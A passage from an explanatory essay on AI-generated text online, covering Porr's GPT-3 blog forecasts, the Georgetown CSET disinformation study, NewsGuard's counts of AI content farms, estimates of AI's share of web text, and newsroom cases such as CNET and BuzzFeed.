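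A similar company now exists, though it didn't start from scratch. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how Brown Brothers Media bought failing news sites and filled them with AI-written content. The company stopped publishing in September 2026, at least temporarily, after Dupré and Christian's investigation for the technology site Futurism. In his comparison with cars, Porr treats an old company as a burden, but Brown Brothers paid for old names, presumably because an established site already has readers and a place in search results, which are harder to get than text.

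### A flood of mediocre posts, or a higher bar?

Porr told Hao in August 2020 that publishing had become so easy that there might be a flood of mediocre blog posts. Porr thought the value of online content would fall a lot as a result. Porr was more hopeful in the 2021 interview, predicting that AI would write the mediocre but necessary material, which would "raise the bar for content", and that readers would expect "higher-value writing from a person".

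The two forecasts are mostly compatible, because a flood of cheap text can make the average post less valuable and a very good one more valuable. Porr told Hao that the barrier to entry had become low, referring to publishing a post, and told Smith that it would become "a lot higher", referring to succeeding as a writer.

The hopeful forecast depends on readers finding the better writing, and Porr didn't explain how they would. If people can't judge an article before they click, a good one loses visitors to the flood of generated text like any other. TechTalks suggested that human curators, such as newsletter writers who recommend articles, would become more valuable. Smith worried that readers might see so much mediocre writing that "we'll forget what beautiful is".

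Porr's reassurance about jobs is harder to accept. Smith summarized him as confident that these programs wouldn't replace human writers. Input's *AI is finally coming for my job* had earlier attributed a report of the same view to MIT Technology Review, but it does not appear in Hao's article. If 133 people do the work of 200, the other 67 lose their jobs, and Smith remarked that "efficiency" probably meant firing people. BuzzFeed could keep all 200 and publish more, but then it would save nothing on salaries. Porr's two claims are compatible only if "won't replace" means that the profession will survive with fewer people, as farming did after the mechanical reaper.

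### Misinformation and the Georgetown study

Porr said very little about misinformation. The disclosure post doesn't mention it, and in the interview with Hao, Porr's worry was clickbait. Hao, not Porr, linked this to OpenAI's older fear that people would use its models to mass-produce falsehoods. The two dangers differ in principle, because a content farm only needs people to click, while a propagandist needs at least some of them to believe what they read.

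Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested the second danger. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, they tried GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. It excelled at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, though the researchers couldn't tell how followers would respond. When a person wrote the prompts and chose the outputs, it took only minutes to produce messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups. In a small test, it also rewrote news articles reasonably well to fit a given slant.

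In the study's sixth task, the share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected. But they answered the survey right after reading, so the result doesn't show a lasting change of mind.

The remaining task was the closest to Porr's blog: GPT-3 had to write a medium-length story from a headline. It performed well but became consistent only after fine-tuning. When the prompt was a New York Times headline, only 52% of the results matched the newspaper's style, by the researchers' automatic measure. In an interview on CSET's website, Drew Lohn, who co-wrote the study, was unsure how many propagandists wanted long articles. So Porr had demonstrated the kind of writing that mattered least for disinformation, and short posts, which suited GPT-3 better, were the bigger risk.

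The researchers concluded that GPT-3 would help people who run such campaigns produce far more, but would not replace all of them. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their judgment that no existing system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US election.

The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) praised the research but attacked headlines about GPT-3 duping readers. It argued that GPT-3's output needed heavy human selection even for tweets, and that troll farms already had people who could invent lies more cheaply. The first point is fair, but CSET had also made it, by studying teams of people and machines. The second ignores scale, because one operator with GPT-3 can try hundreds of variants and keep what works. The article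 also exaggerates GPT-3's weakness when it says the model is as likely to produce gibberish about George Washington as a correct sentence, since Porr's blog alone shows that the model was better than that.

### Influence campaigns in 2026

Propagandists now use AI text on a large scale. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms", sites that publish large amounts of AI-written news without disclosing it. It linked 358 of them, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites look like local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

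Many of the others exist to earn advertising money, but they also spread falsehoods. One, called News 24, published a made-up story that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the halftime performer, though Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. Advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies appeared beside the story. Porr's worry about clickbait and OpenAI's fear are the same here, because people who run a site only for clicks will publish a lie if it attracts them.

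The same is true of video. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels with artificial newsreaders and scripts written by language models. One of its videos falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port in Mykolaiv, Ukraine. The nearly two billion views don't show that viewers believed the videos, just as visits to Porr's blog didn't show that readers enjoyed it.

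How a story spreads still matters more than who or what wrote it. NewsGuard traced the path of a false claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. The claim went from an AI content farm to Russian state media, and then to large American social media accounts. This supports CSET's advice to target fake accounts and other means of distribution instead of trying to identify machine-written text.

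Chatbots have become another means of distribution, which neither Porr nor the Georgetown researchers discussed. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that sites of unknown origin targeted important US House races. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, but ChatGPT drew on them in its answers, so such sites can reach voters who never visit them.

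### How much text AI now writes

The flood of AI-generated text that Porr expected has arrived, but its size depends on what one counts. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran 55,400 English-language articles through three detection programs. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* covers English-language pages of every kind, old and new. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), covers the same range of pages in all languages, 5.1 million in total. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers.

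| Source | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New articles, early 2026 | 50% (mainly AI-written) |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% |

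Graphite's figure for the share of new articles that come from AI has stayed close to 50% since early 2025, which Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) took as a sign that growth had levelled off. But Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Both findings can be right, because AI articles will keep accumulating on the web even if they stay at half of new articles, and Visokay and colleagues also counted sites that don't publish articles, such as those of shops and hair salons.

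The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages, so Pew's figure should have been higher than theirs. But Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' mistakes and left out pages with very little text. Pew's "over a third" is also uncertain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew notes that these are not a random sample.

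Counts of content farms vary even more. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reported NewsGuard's first total, 49 sites, in May 2023. By March 2026 the total had grown about sixtyfold, partly because detection improved. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. NewsGuard's list is probably far from complete. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, require strong evidence that a site publishes without much human oversight before listing it.

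Large amounts of AI-written text now also appear on Substack, where Porr started his GPT-3 blog. In *Scamming Substack?*, Storr describes AI-written self-help there, often published anonymously on blogs with vague names. He calls it "gruel", meaning that it is thin and tasteless but vaguely supposed to be good for you.

### Text published and text read

Most AI text is on pages that few people are likely to see. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most-linked group. The two least-linked groups accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but they suggest that counting pages overstates how much AI text people read. Similarly, the streaming service Deezer reported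 in October 2026 that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams.

According to eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*, an earlier Graphite study found that people had written 86% of the top-ranking pages on Google and AI 14%. It is fairer to compare that 14% with AI's share of all pages than with its share of new articles, which is about half, because Google also ranks pages from before ChatGPT. AI's share of all pages was roughly 11% at the start of 2025, estimated from Visokay and colleagues' figures, so Google was not obviously holding AI text back. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones but did not measure it.

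Google has an incentive to hold back bad pages, and it has done so before. CJR's *Is AI software a partner for journalism, or a disaster?* (2023) recalls the content farms of 2009 and 2010, which paid people tiny sums to write articles around popular search terms. They seemed to threaten journalism until Google changed its rankings to push down low-quality pages. McAllister quotes Google's rule as it stood in January 2022, which allowed action against automatically generated text meant to manipulate rankings rather than help users. In March 2024 Google introduced a broader rule against "scaled content abuse", which covers mass-produced pages whether people or software write them. A company built on Porr's plan could therefore produce text cheaply and still quickly lose its readers if Google lowered its rankings.

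### Newsrooms and writers' jobs

Porr thought GPT-3 might speed up even factual reporting. Russell and colleagues have since found that newspapers use AI most in weather reports, which are among their most factual material. They also found more AI text in newspapers with a circulation under 100,000 (9.3% of articles) than in larger ones (1.7%). This fits Porr's 2021 remark that automation could chip away at newsrooms that were already short of staff.

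The factual errors that Porr warned about also appeared. Articles that the detector labelled as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain made-up claims as human-written ones. Only 7 of 200 flagged articles told readers that AI had been used. Several of the researchers work for Pangram, the company that makes the detector, but a second program gave the same result in 88% of cases.

The technology site CNET came closer to Porr's plan to have machines write drafts and humans edit them. According to CJR, the site quietly published AI-assisted articles around the end of 2022 and said that editors had checked them all. Many contained errors and some contained plagiarism, and CNET's owner paused the project. The light editing Porr had in mind would not be enough for factual articles.

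BuzzFeed announced in early 2023 that it would use OpenAI's software, and its share price more than doubled. But it planned to use the software for quizzes and to personalise content, not to produce the same articles with a third fewer writers. According to CJR, its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told staff that the plan was not about reducing the workforce. BuzzFeed had already cut 12% of its staff in late 2022, and it closed its news division in April 2023. Those cuts came too early to credit to AI. Porr's staffing estimate is hard to test because a struggling media company has reasons to employ fewer writers whether or not a machine can do their work.
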